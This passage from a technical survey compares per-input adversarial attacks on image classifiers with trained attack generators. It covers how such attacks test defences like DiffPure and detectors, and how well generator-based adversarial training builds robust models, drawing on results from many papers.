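A per-input search also did best in the targeted tests. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations at each step, averaged 56.6%. The best generator, M3D, averaged 46.8%, ahead of the everywhere attack at 41.3% and TTP at 29.9%. M3D trains against two classifiers and penalises disagreement between them, so that the generator can't exploit the quirks of one. TTP's figure may be too low, because it succeeded on only 71.1% of images against ResNet-50 in this benchmark, compared with 97.0% in Naseer and colleagues'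 own tests. The benchmark also did not test the everywhere technique with CFM, a combination that had clearly beaten TTP.

The results on the five defences need careful interpretation. One defence is a classifier with adversarial training. Another, RS, classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The other three, DiffPure, HGD and NRP, try to remove the perturbation before classification.

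Against the adversarially trained classifier, FGSM scored 40.0%, I-FGSM 39.7% and LTP 41.1%. The benchmark's formula counts images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack as successes, and the similar scores from such different attacks suggest that most of the successes were images of this kind. The targeted results support this, because every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against this classifier, and ordinary mistakes rarely match a label chosen beforehand.

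OPS scored 45.2% against the robust classifier but only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. It would be surprising for a robust classifier to be so much easier to fool, so this result needs an independent check.

Targeted transfer to robust models also depends strongly on the perturbation budget. Naseer and colleagues report that TTP succeeded against a ResNet-50 with light adversarial training 4.6% of the time with a budget of 16 and 46.8% with a budget of 32. These transfer attacks were all made without knowledge of the defence, so a low success rate doesn't show that the defence would resist an adaptive attack.

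### New data and new labels

A generator trained on one kind of image can attack another. CDA, short for Cross-Domain Attack, trains its generator on images such as paintings or cartoons, then uses it to attack photographs. Its loss compares the classifier's outputs for the altered and original images, instead of depending on the altered image alone.

Naseer and colleagues tested the same idea with TTP. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP trained on paintings made DenseNet-121 output the target label for 84.8% of photographs, compared with 81.6% when it was trained on photographs. On VGG-19, training on paintings was less successful, at 73.1% compared with 78.2%. An attacker apparently doesn't need ordinary photographs to alter during training. But TTP still needed 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each target category, and the surrogate was also trained on ImageNet.

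Replacing all of the target model's training data reduced attack success far more than changing its architecture to DenseNet-121 or VGG-19. Naseer and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained only on "stylised" images, which are photographs repainted in other styles so that texture becomes a poor guide to the category. TTP's success rate fell to 30.2%, and CDA's to 9.2%. Against a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs, TTP succeeded 87.4% of the time.

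In most transfer tests, the surrogate and the target classify images into the same 1,000 ImageNet categories and are usually trained on the same photographs. But an attacker facing a commercial service typically knows neither its training data nor its full list of labels.

*Everywhere Attack* includes a small test of this kind. The researchers made targeted examples with a lightly robust ResNet-50 and sent 100 of them to Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that returns a list of labels. They counted a success if the target label, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. With the same surrogate, the attacks had done much better on ImageNet classifiers:

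| Attack | Average over four ImageNet classifiers | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 46.0% | 6% |
| Logit loss, everywhere | 55.9% | 11% |
| CFM | 64.9% | 26% |
| CFM, everywhere | 71.2% | 47% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the simplest attack lost almost nine tenths of its success and the strongest about a third, even though the criterion for success against the service was more lenient. Differences between attacks that look modest on ImageNet classifiers can therefore be much larger on an unfamiliar system. The test did not include TTP or C-GSP, so it does not show whether giving a generator information about the target category would help against a service with different labels.

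## Which approach tests a defence more reliably?

One adversarial example within the budget proves that a defence has a weakness. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, since an attacker needs only one working method while a defender has to show that no method works.

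The robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy. If an attack leaves it with 60% accuracy, at most 60% of the inputs are safe within the attack's perturbation budget, and possibly none are. A more reliable attack brings this bound closer to the true value. Speed, a generator's main advantage, matters little in a one-off test because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

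### Why a generator's failure is weaker evidence

A per-input search can fail on an image because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search was poor. The evaluator can investigate by giving that image more steps, more restarts or a different loss. A generator can also fail because of the amortisation gap, where better performance on other images comes at the expense of performance on this one.

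In the earlier example with two inputs, separate perturbations raised each loss by 0.3, while the best shared perturbation raised each by only 0.1. If the classifier mislabels an input once its loss rises by 0.2, separate searches would fool it on both inputs, but a generator that outputs the shared perturbation would fool it on neither. An evaluator using this generator would measure a robust accuracy of 100% when the true value is 0%.

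Averaging the loss can cause a similar problem. A generator that raises the losses on two inputs by 0.5 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that raises both by 0.25, but it fools the classifier on only one input instead of two. AdvGAN averages its training loss over images, but largely avoids this problem by using the Carlini-Wagner loss, which stops improving once the label has changed.

A generator can still be useful in a test. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. If a search and a generator each reduce a model's accuracy to 60%, together they reduce it to between 20% and 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

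### AdvGAN against robust classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on classifiers with three kinds of adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The first kind used FGSM examples, the second added FGSM examples made on other models, and the third used examples from an iterative search. These are the attack success rates for the third kind:

| Classifier with iterative adversarial training | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
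|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.75% |
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of classifier and defence. The exception was model B with iterative training, where FGSM did better.

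However, none of these attackers knew about the defence. They constructed all their examples against the undefended classifier, and Xiao and colleagues then tested them on the defended one. The results therefore measure how well the examples transfer, which may be why the single-step FGSM sometimes beat the much slower optimisation attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model.

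An attack on the defended model itself can do far more damage. Under twenty steps of PGD, Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on more than half of the images, while AdvGAN, with the same budget, succeeded on about a fifth of images against a similar Wide ResNet.

The success rates may also include images that the defended classifiers mislabelled without any attack. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded more often against iterative adversarial training than against the other two kinds, although it is normally the strongest of the three. Adversarial training tends to make classifiers less accurate on clean images, so errors on those images could explain the result. They would raise all three attacks' rates by a similar amount and leave AdvGAN's lead mostly unchanged.

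AdvGAN did better against the defended version of model B when it had less access to the undefended version. It succeeded on 12.2% of digits when trained against a copy of the undefended model, but on 6.6% when trained with that model's own gradients. Neither generator was trained against the defended model, so more access to the undefended one need not have made the attack stronger.

### The MNIST challenge

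Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to attack a robust digit classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They published the architecture and training code but kept the parameters secret until October 2017. AdvGAN won this black-box contest, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%.

Xiao and colleagues also trained AdvGAN with the gradients of a public model from the same group. The resulting attack reduced the model's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% under PGD and 91.69% under their optimisation attack. This result is the best evidence that a generator can test a defence well.

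The PGD baseline was probably weak, though. After Mądry and colleagues released the secret model, they opened a white-box leaderboard for it. There, 100-step PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 92.52% from one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The public and secret models have different parameters, so small differences between their results mean little, but running PGD with restarts seems to remove most of AdvGAN's lead.

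Twelve later entries on the white-box leaderboard left less than 88.93%:

| Attack on the released secret model | Year | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| First-order attack on the logit difference | 2018 | 88.85% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, combined settings | 2019 | 88.56% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% |

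Most of the well-known methods on the list optimise each input separately. Zheng's *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* takes an intermediate approach, optimising the data distribution so that each adversarial example depends on the others.

When the challenge closed in May 2022, the best attack had reduced accuracy by only 1.62 percentage points more than the first leaderboard entry for PGD with 50 restarts, a difference of 162 of the 10,000 test digits. Such small gains from very different attacks suggest, but don't prove, that 88% is close to this classifier's true robust accuracy.

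### When gradients mislead

Gradient masking, as in defensive distillation, can stop gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design necessarily causes gradient masking, and they identify three causes.

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

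Athalye and colleagues get around steps that have no useful gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the defence unchanged to get the classifier's output, but replace the step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds $x$ to one decimal place, giving $r$, and the classifier's score is $3r-1$. The true gradient with respect to $x$ is zero almost everywhere. If the attacker treats rounding as leaving $x$ unchanged, the gradient is 3, which correctly shows that raising $x$ far enough will raise the score.

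The second cause is randomness, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, averaging ten draws per step reduced accuracy to 0%.

Some defences run the input through a long chain of computations, through which gradients can shrink to nothing or become enormous. An attacker can use BPDA to bypass the chain, or change variables and search only among inputs that the chain would leave unchanged.

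Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping to the budget that each defence claimed to withstand. Three of them show how large the errors in the original evaluations were:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
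| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding left about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding made the classifier less robust. The original results already suggested that the gradients were misleading, because examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

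An evaluator should also be suspicious if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or if a much larger budget doesn't help. With no limit on the perturbation, every attack should succeed on every image, so any failure means the attack is at fault.

### When a learned attacker helps

Training a generator does not in itself solve gradient masking. The gradient for the generator's parameters passes through the defended model:

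$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}\,\ell\big(f(x'),y\big),\qquad x'=x+G_\theta(x)$$

If the defence makes the last factor zero, the generator learns nothing, just as a per-input search would get no direction to follow.

A learned attacker helps when it has a source of information other than the target's gradients. AdvGAN can train without those gradients by using a copy of the target fitted to the target's outputs. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) proposes training substitute models to attack defences with obfuscated gradients. But an attacker with a good substitute can also run a separate search on it for each input, so the advantage comes from the substitute's gradients, and amortisation adds only speed.

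A network can also learn to imitate the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained one on the inputs and outputs of a diffusion model that cleans images, and used it in place of the defence when computing gradients. The experiment covered only 100 images and took about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it to create the training pairs. A direct gradient attack on a weaker version of the defence, with nine denoising steps, succeeded in 96 GPU hours. The cleaned images also varied visibly from run to run, which is a problem for a network that produces only one output per input.

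Defense-GAN replaces each input digit with the closest one its GAN can generate, assuming that the GAN can't generate adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues searched the outputs of the defence's own GAN and found digits that were close to the originals but that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, but the actual defence only approximates the closest digit, and so changes them. Attacking the actual defence required BPDA, a pixel-based method, which succeeded only 45% of the time. Searching the generative model therefore disproved the assumption behind the defence, but testing the actual system required a pixel-based attack.

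### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels them. It first mixes the image with random noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and a smaller $\alpha$ means more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The noise should drown out the perturbation, but too much of it would also erase the object.

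Attacking DiffPure requires the gradient through all its denoising steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs a constant amount of memory. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images using AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 random draws per gradient. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best classifier of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

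When researchers replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness made the defence stronger, but it may also have made the gradients less useful. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that much of the overestimate of DiffPure's robustness came from the adjoint method, whose accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced the full denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that they could compute its gradient directly. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws for expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 63.60% under AutoAttack, 74.38%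 under the adjoint method and 81.45% under BPDA. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT for testing diffusion-based purification defences.

Several groups then tried to improve the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to Chen and colleagues' method of the same name, adds losses at intermediate denoising steps. *ADBM* (2024) uses exact gradients with many steps and random draws, and reports that increasing either number did not raise the success rate. *DiffHammer* (2024), by Wang, Fu and colleagues (not the group behind the 2026 benchmark), argues that averaging gradients over all random draws misleads the search, and that testing each example only once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can try again.

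In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier gradient code. In some implementations, rounding probably caused the gradient computation to call the diffusion model with slightly different time values from those used in denoising. Others ignored some of the ways the input affects the output.

The second error was especially serious for MimicDiffusion, a defence that draws a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Restoring the missing gradients reduced robust accuracy to 2.73% when one wrong label in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and to 25.78% when the majority label counted.

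How an evaluator counts failures can matter as much as the gradients. Suppose the classifier mislabels an adversarial image after 10% of purifications. The defence passes a single test 90% of the time, but it passes all ten of ten independent tests only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time. If the classifier instead takes a majority vote over ten purifications, it almost never mislabels the image.

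| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | Classifier | What counts as a failure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | Wrong after one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with 200 steps | WideResNet-28-10 | Wrong after one purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 20 steps | WideResNet-28-10 | Wrong after any of 20 purifications | 30.86% |
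| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack with up to 100 steps | WideResNet-70-16 | Wrong after any of 10 purifications | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack with up to 100 steps | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of 10 purifications wrong | 39.45% |

When Kassis and colleagues counted only a single purification, their attack with corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in ten steps, close to Lee and Kim's result after 200 steps. Much of the further drop to 17.19% therefore comes from the stricter count. Some of that drop may be due to luck, because the attack tests ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops as soon as it succeeds. Running the same test with random perturbations would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

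Better gradients also made the special attacks unnecessary. The DiffHammer attack left DiffPure with a majority vote at 38.28% accuracy, which differs from the standard attack's result by three images out of 256. It left GDMP, another diffusion defence, at 25.39%, while the standard attack left it at 16.8%.

Kassis and colleagues then dropped the norm limit. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, because the purifier's noise easily hides changes to individual pixels. The attack limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier was 3.13%. On ImageNet, where the vote used fewer purifications, its accuracy was 0%.

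The low-frequency attack doesn't refute the original claim about an L∞ budget of 8/255, for which the majority-vote result of 39.45% is more relevant. But Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen kinds of attack, and the low-frequency attack is good evidence against that. It reduced accuracy to 0.78% even when an adversarially trained classifier followed the purification.

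*TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purification falls to 0.0% under the low-frequency attack, and reports that its new defence does substantially better. The paper tested only 64 images in each of three trials because the attack is slow. Given the history of DiffPure, this result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

All the successful attacks on DiffPure described here optimise each image separately. Better gradients and fairer counting of failures made them stronger, and none needed a trained generator.

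### Detectors

A detector tries to flag adversarial inputs instead of labelling them correctly. One of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues examined was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which it calculates from an input's distances to its neighbours. Its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack, which failed. Athalye and colleagues found that the detector missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, even when the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker can make such examples by raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner loss. An attacker can therefore defeat a detector by changing one setting of a per-input attack, without switching to a generator.

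A detector trained on pixel attacks may have even more trouble with attacks made through an image model. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, distinguish attacks that change pixels directly, usually under a norm limit, from attacks that change a model's internal representation. If the detector has learned to spot fine noise, it will probably miss a change in texture or shape. The low-frequency attack exploits a similar weakness in purifiers.

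Adversarial examples from trained generators could be easier or harder to detect than those from per-input searches. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, which a detector could learn from a few examples. AdvGAN's generator, by contrast, trains against a discriminator, which is itself a detector for that generator's output. In 500 comparisons, people judged AdvGAN's altered photographs more realistic than the originals 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, but a detector might still find differences that people can't see.

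An evaluator can check whether a detector generalises by fitting it to examples from one kind of attack and testing it on the other, at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that flags 5% of clean images, 90% of PGD examples and only 5% of a generator's examples would be useless against that generator. Even a good result would apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) adapts PGD to evade detection.

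## Which examples train a more robust model?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The inner problem is the familiar per-input attack. The outer problem adjusts the classifier's parameters $w$ to lower the loss that this attack reaches. With PGD as the attack, one training step goes as follows:

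1. The trainer takes a batch of images and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. PGD takes several gradient steps on the perturbations, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed.
3. The classifier labels the perturbed images, and one gradient step on its parameters lowers the loss.
4. The trainer discards the perturbations, because the classifier has changed.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for CIFAR-10, so each training step takes eight forward-and-backward passes instead of the one in ordinary training. Jiang, Chen and colleagues timed a ten-step version on CIFAR-10 in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2018). One pass through the training set took 1,311 seconds, compared with 107 for ordinary training.

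A generator could replace the inner search with a single pass. However, the classifier changes after every training step, so the generator has to keep training for as long as the classifier does.

### A pool of generators

Baluja and Fischer proposed using their ATNs for adversarial training. Earlier work had found that adversarial training helped only against the attack used in training, and Baluja and Fischer hoped that more diverse examples would fix this. They suggested training a set of ATNs, each with its own target label, on a saved copy of the partly trained classifier. These ATNs would supply a fraction of each training batch, using only examples that fooled the current classifier and stayed close to the original image. Whenever an ATN stopped producing such examples, a new one with another random target label would replace it.

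Training new generators repeatedly looks computationally feasible. One ImageNet generator took 128,000 passes through the classifier to train. Seven-step PGD needs about 8.4 million attack passes to cover ImageNet's 1.2 million training images once. That many passes would train about 65 new generators, not counting the generators' own computation.

Baluja and Fischer did not test the proposal. A generator's examples would drop out of training once the classifier resists them, so the classifier could later become vulnerable to them again.

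The later experiments below used one continuously updated generator instead of a changing pool, so they don't test the proposal directly. But they show what a learned attacker needs in order to be useful.

### Generative Adversarial Trainer

*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) alternates between updating a generator and a classifier. The generator takes the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the image and outputs a perturbation. The generator's loss is the probability of the correct label plus a penalty on the perturbation's squared L2 length. The classifier then trains on clean and perturbed images with equal weight.

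Training with the generator raised accuracy on clean images from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Training on single-step gradient attacks raised it by less than 1.5 points on either dataset, but took only a quarter to a third as long.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy at a range of perturbation sizes, but they tested only single-step attacks and had no PGD-trained classifier for comparison. Their classifier did better than one trained on FGSM examples, but that is little evidence of how accurate it would be under PGD.

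### How a classifier beats a weak generator

Jiang and colleagues tested three learned attackers on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255). The simplest receives only the image. Another also receives the gradient of the loss at that image. The third applies this gradient-fed network twice, with a new gradient the second time. They report the worst of five runs for each method:

| Attacker used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Under 20-step PGD | Under 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
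|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported | 1,311 |
| Generator, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | not reported | 294 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| The same generator, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

Without the gradient, the classifier learned to label clean images very well but gained no robustness.

A small game shows how this can happen. Suppose only two perturbations matter, A and B, and the classifier can respond in three ways:

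| What the classifier learns | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Resist A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Resist B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Resist both partly | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robust choice is to partly resist both A and B, which keeps the worst loss to 0.4. But if the generator produces only A, the classifier can reduce its training loss to 0.1 by resisting A alone, even though a search that finds B still raises the loss to 1.0. If the generator then switches to B, the classifier can switch too, and they may keep alternating. PGD avoids most of this because it runs a new search against the current classifier, so it finds B as soon as B becomes the weak point.

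The game also supports Baluja and Fischer's argument for diversity. If the generator uses A with probability $p$, resisting A alone has an average loss of $1-0.9p$, which is below 0.4 only if $p$ is above two thirds. By symmetry, resisting B alone has a loss below 0.4 only if $p$ is below one third. Partial resistance to both is therefore the best choice when the generator uses each perturbation at least a third of the time. However, a diverse generator helps only if its perturbations include the ones that would harm the classifier most.

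The gradient helps because it gives the generator information about where the classifier is currently weak. A generator that receives only the image as input has to store this information in its parameters, and the stored information becomes outdated as the classifier changes.

Jiang and colleagues say the methods of Baluja and Fischer and of Xiao and colleagues fail against PGD on CIFAR because their generators lack this gradient. Baluja and Fischer never trained a robust classifier, so this result doesn't cover their pool. Still, the image-only generator's failure is a good reason to doubt that a pool of ordinary ATNs would work unchanged.

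### Is a learned attacker better than PGD?

The gradient-fed generators in the table appear to beat PGD training by four to seven points, although Jiang and colleagues took the PGD result for CIFAR-10 from earlier work. Their CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because they trained the PGD baseline themselves, and the gain is similar. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 23.75% after PGD training, 28.67% with the one-step generator and 31.03% with the two-step one.

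Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that the published settings did not let them reproduce the CIFAR-10 results, in which training against the learned attacker gave better robustness than PGD training. They had no access to the original code, so they wrote their own version and trained it with the settings they used for their other classifiers. It kept 48.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while their PGD-trained classifier kept 50.03%.

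PGD baselines vary a lot. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had released kept 45.88% accuracy under the same attack. With a larger network, early stopping and a better weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), PGD training reached 54.52%, slightly above the best result from Jiang and colleagues, who used a network of the same size. The training settings made more difference than the choice between PGD and a generator.

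The time saved also depends on how many PGD steps the baseline uses. By the timings above, each step adds about 120 seconds to an epoch, so the two-step generator took about as long as PGD training with six steps, and the one-step generator about as long as four. The two-step generator saved 39% and the one-step generator 53% against ten-step PGD, but they would save about 15% and 35% against the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

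Jiang and colleagues report even higher accuracy for a variant that changes the training labels as well as the images. It kept 79.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 73.46% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. These results need caution because Jiang and colleagues did not test the variant against an attack that imitates the features of images from other categories. When Dong and colleagues tested another defence, feature scattering, it kept 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.45% under that attack.

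*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) combines a learned attacker with a separate search for each image. It trains a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to choose the direction and size of each attack step. The paper reports that training against this attacker produces significantly more robust models than training against the earlier convolutional attackers, and that the attacker has far fewer parameters to train.

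### Adversarial Distributional Training

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) explains the interest in generators by the lack of diversity in multi-step gradient attacks. Dong and colleagues address this problem directly. Their Adversarial Distributional Training (ADT) replaces the single worst perturbation for each image with a distribution $p$ over perturbations:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \max_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda H(p)\Big\}$$

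All the perturbations must lie within the budget. As in the earlier remedy for mode collapse, $H(p)$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ is its weight. Dong and colleagues use $\lambda=0.01$. Without the entropy term, ADT would become ordinary adversarial training.

They have three ways to represent the distribution. The explicit version gives each colour value its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and samples a perturbation as

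$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$$

where $r$ is normally distributed noise. For example, with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, noise of $-1$ gives a change of $0.46\varepsilon$ and noise of $+1$ gives $0.91\varepsilon$. For each image, the attack takes seven gradient steps on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and averages five samples per step. This requires 35 passes instead of PGD's seven, and training took nearly five times as long.

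The amortised explicit version trains a generator to output $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Following Jiang and colleagues, Dong and colleagues give the generator gradients as well as the image. One gradient is computed at the clean image and the other at its FGSM version.

The implicit version's generator takes 64 random numbers as an additional input and outputs a perturbation directly. The distribution of these perturbations can have almost any shape, but there is no formula for the probability of a given perturbation, so the entropy can't be computed. Dong and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the random numbers from the perturbation. If the generator ignored its random input, this prediction would be impossible, so rewarding good predictions keeps the perturbations varied. The reward is a lower bound on the entropy, up to a constant.

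The results for CIFAR-10 use an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts only if the classifier withstands all six attacks in the test:

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step PGD | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| ADT, explicit with generator | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
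| ADT, implicit with generator | 88.00% | 52.28% | 49.81% |

The generator versions scored less than a point below the slow explicit version. Dong and colleagues suspect the generator's limited capacity keeps it from finding the right distribution for every image, which is an example of the amortisation gap. But training with a generator was nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

ADT also did better than PGD training on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, with the same budget, its accuracy under all the attacks was between 26.8% and 27.1%, compared with 24.5% for PGD training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its accuracy was between 74.1% and 75.6% with a budget of 4/255, compared with 73.4%. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because on CIFAR-10 the gradient-free attack SPSA reduced accuracy less than the white-box attacks did, and ADT still did better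 than PGD training under SPSA.

However, the advantage almost disappeared when compared with the improved PGD training. Under 100-step PGD, that classifier kept 54.20% accuracy, the explicit version of ADT 55.01%, and the two generator versions 54.58% and 54.43%. The generator versions' gains of less than half a point could easily come from chance differences between training runs. The main advantage of generators in ADT is therefore that they match PGD training in about half the time.

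Some evidence suggests that diversity itself helps. Samples from the explicit distribution were on average 1.95 apart in the L2 norm, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on diversity, generally increased both the entropy and the classifier's robustness, until very large values reduced robustness. This is better evidence than a comparison between two different methods, because only $\lambda$ changes.

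### Adversarial Example Games

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, also train a generator and a classifier against each other, but they do it to get a better generator. They want examples that transfer to any classifier of a given type, so their problem has the opposite order:

$$\max_g\ \min_w\ \mathbb{E}\ \ell\big(f_w(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)$$

Here $g$ outputs the altered image and $z$ is random noise. In general, the order matters because the player that moves second can respond to the other's choice. Bose and colleagues prove that both orders give the same value if the loss and the set of classifiers are convex and the generator can represent any function within the budget. The resulting classifier would then be as robust as any in that set. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't satisfy these conditions.

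For a linear classifier with two labels, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, as in the earlier example with three inputs. It is the same for every image with a given label, so a generator needs only two patterns, one for each label, to reach the per-input optimum. For neural networks, the best perturbation changes from image to image, which makes the generator's task much harder.

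Bose and colleagues report no robust accuracy for the classifier trained in the game and leave robust training to future work. But they found that the generator became strongest when the classifier also received some form of adversarial training, for example on PGD examples, which are made by per-input search.

On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained classifier resisted a learned attack better than a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples from several other models. With a perturbation budget of 0.03125, the attack generator raised the PGD-trained classifier's error rate from 12.9% to 21.6% and the ResNet-18's from 16.8% to 52.2%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, it raised the PGD-trained classifier's error rate from 0.8% to 5.9%. These were transfer attacks, which are usually weaker than direct ones.

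Dong and colleagues retrained their generators against a finished PGD-trained classifier. The classifier kept 50.46% and 50.36% accuracy, almost the same as under 20-step PGD. PGD training thus protected it against generators with the same budget, while training on an image-only generator gave no protection against PGD. The two kinds of attack are still not interchangeable. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) compared error rates under FGSM and a trained attack network, and concluded that learned attacks are a different class from gradient-based ones.

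### Single-step training

Replacing PGD with one FGSM step also speeds up adversarial training, without needing a generator. Each training step then takes two passes instead of eight. Based on Jiang and colleagues' timings, an epoch would take roughly 230 seconds, compared with 618 for their one-step generator. Training with a generator is therefore faster than training with PGD but slower than training with FGSM.

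A classifier trained on FGSM examples may learn to resist only FGSM. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on targeted FGSM examples, and its accuracy was 79.86% under FGSM but 0.12% under 20-step PGD.

Label leaking is a known cause, but it is a less likely explanation for this result. It can occur with ordinary FGSM, which computes the perturbation from the correct label, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. A targeted attack aims at a wrong label instead. The classifier may have learned a curved loss surface on which a single step overshoots the peak, as in the earlier example with a peak at 0.125 and a budget of 0.25. Training on such examples doesn't penalise the high loss at the peak.

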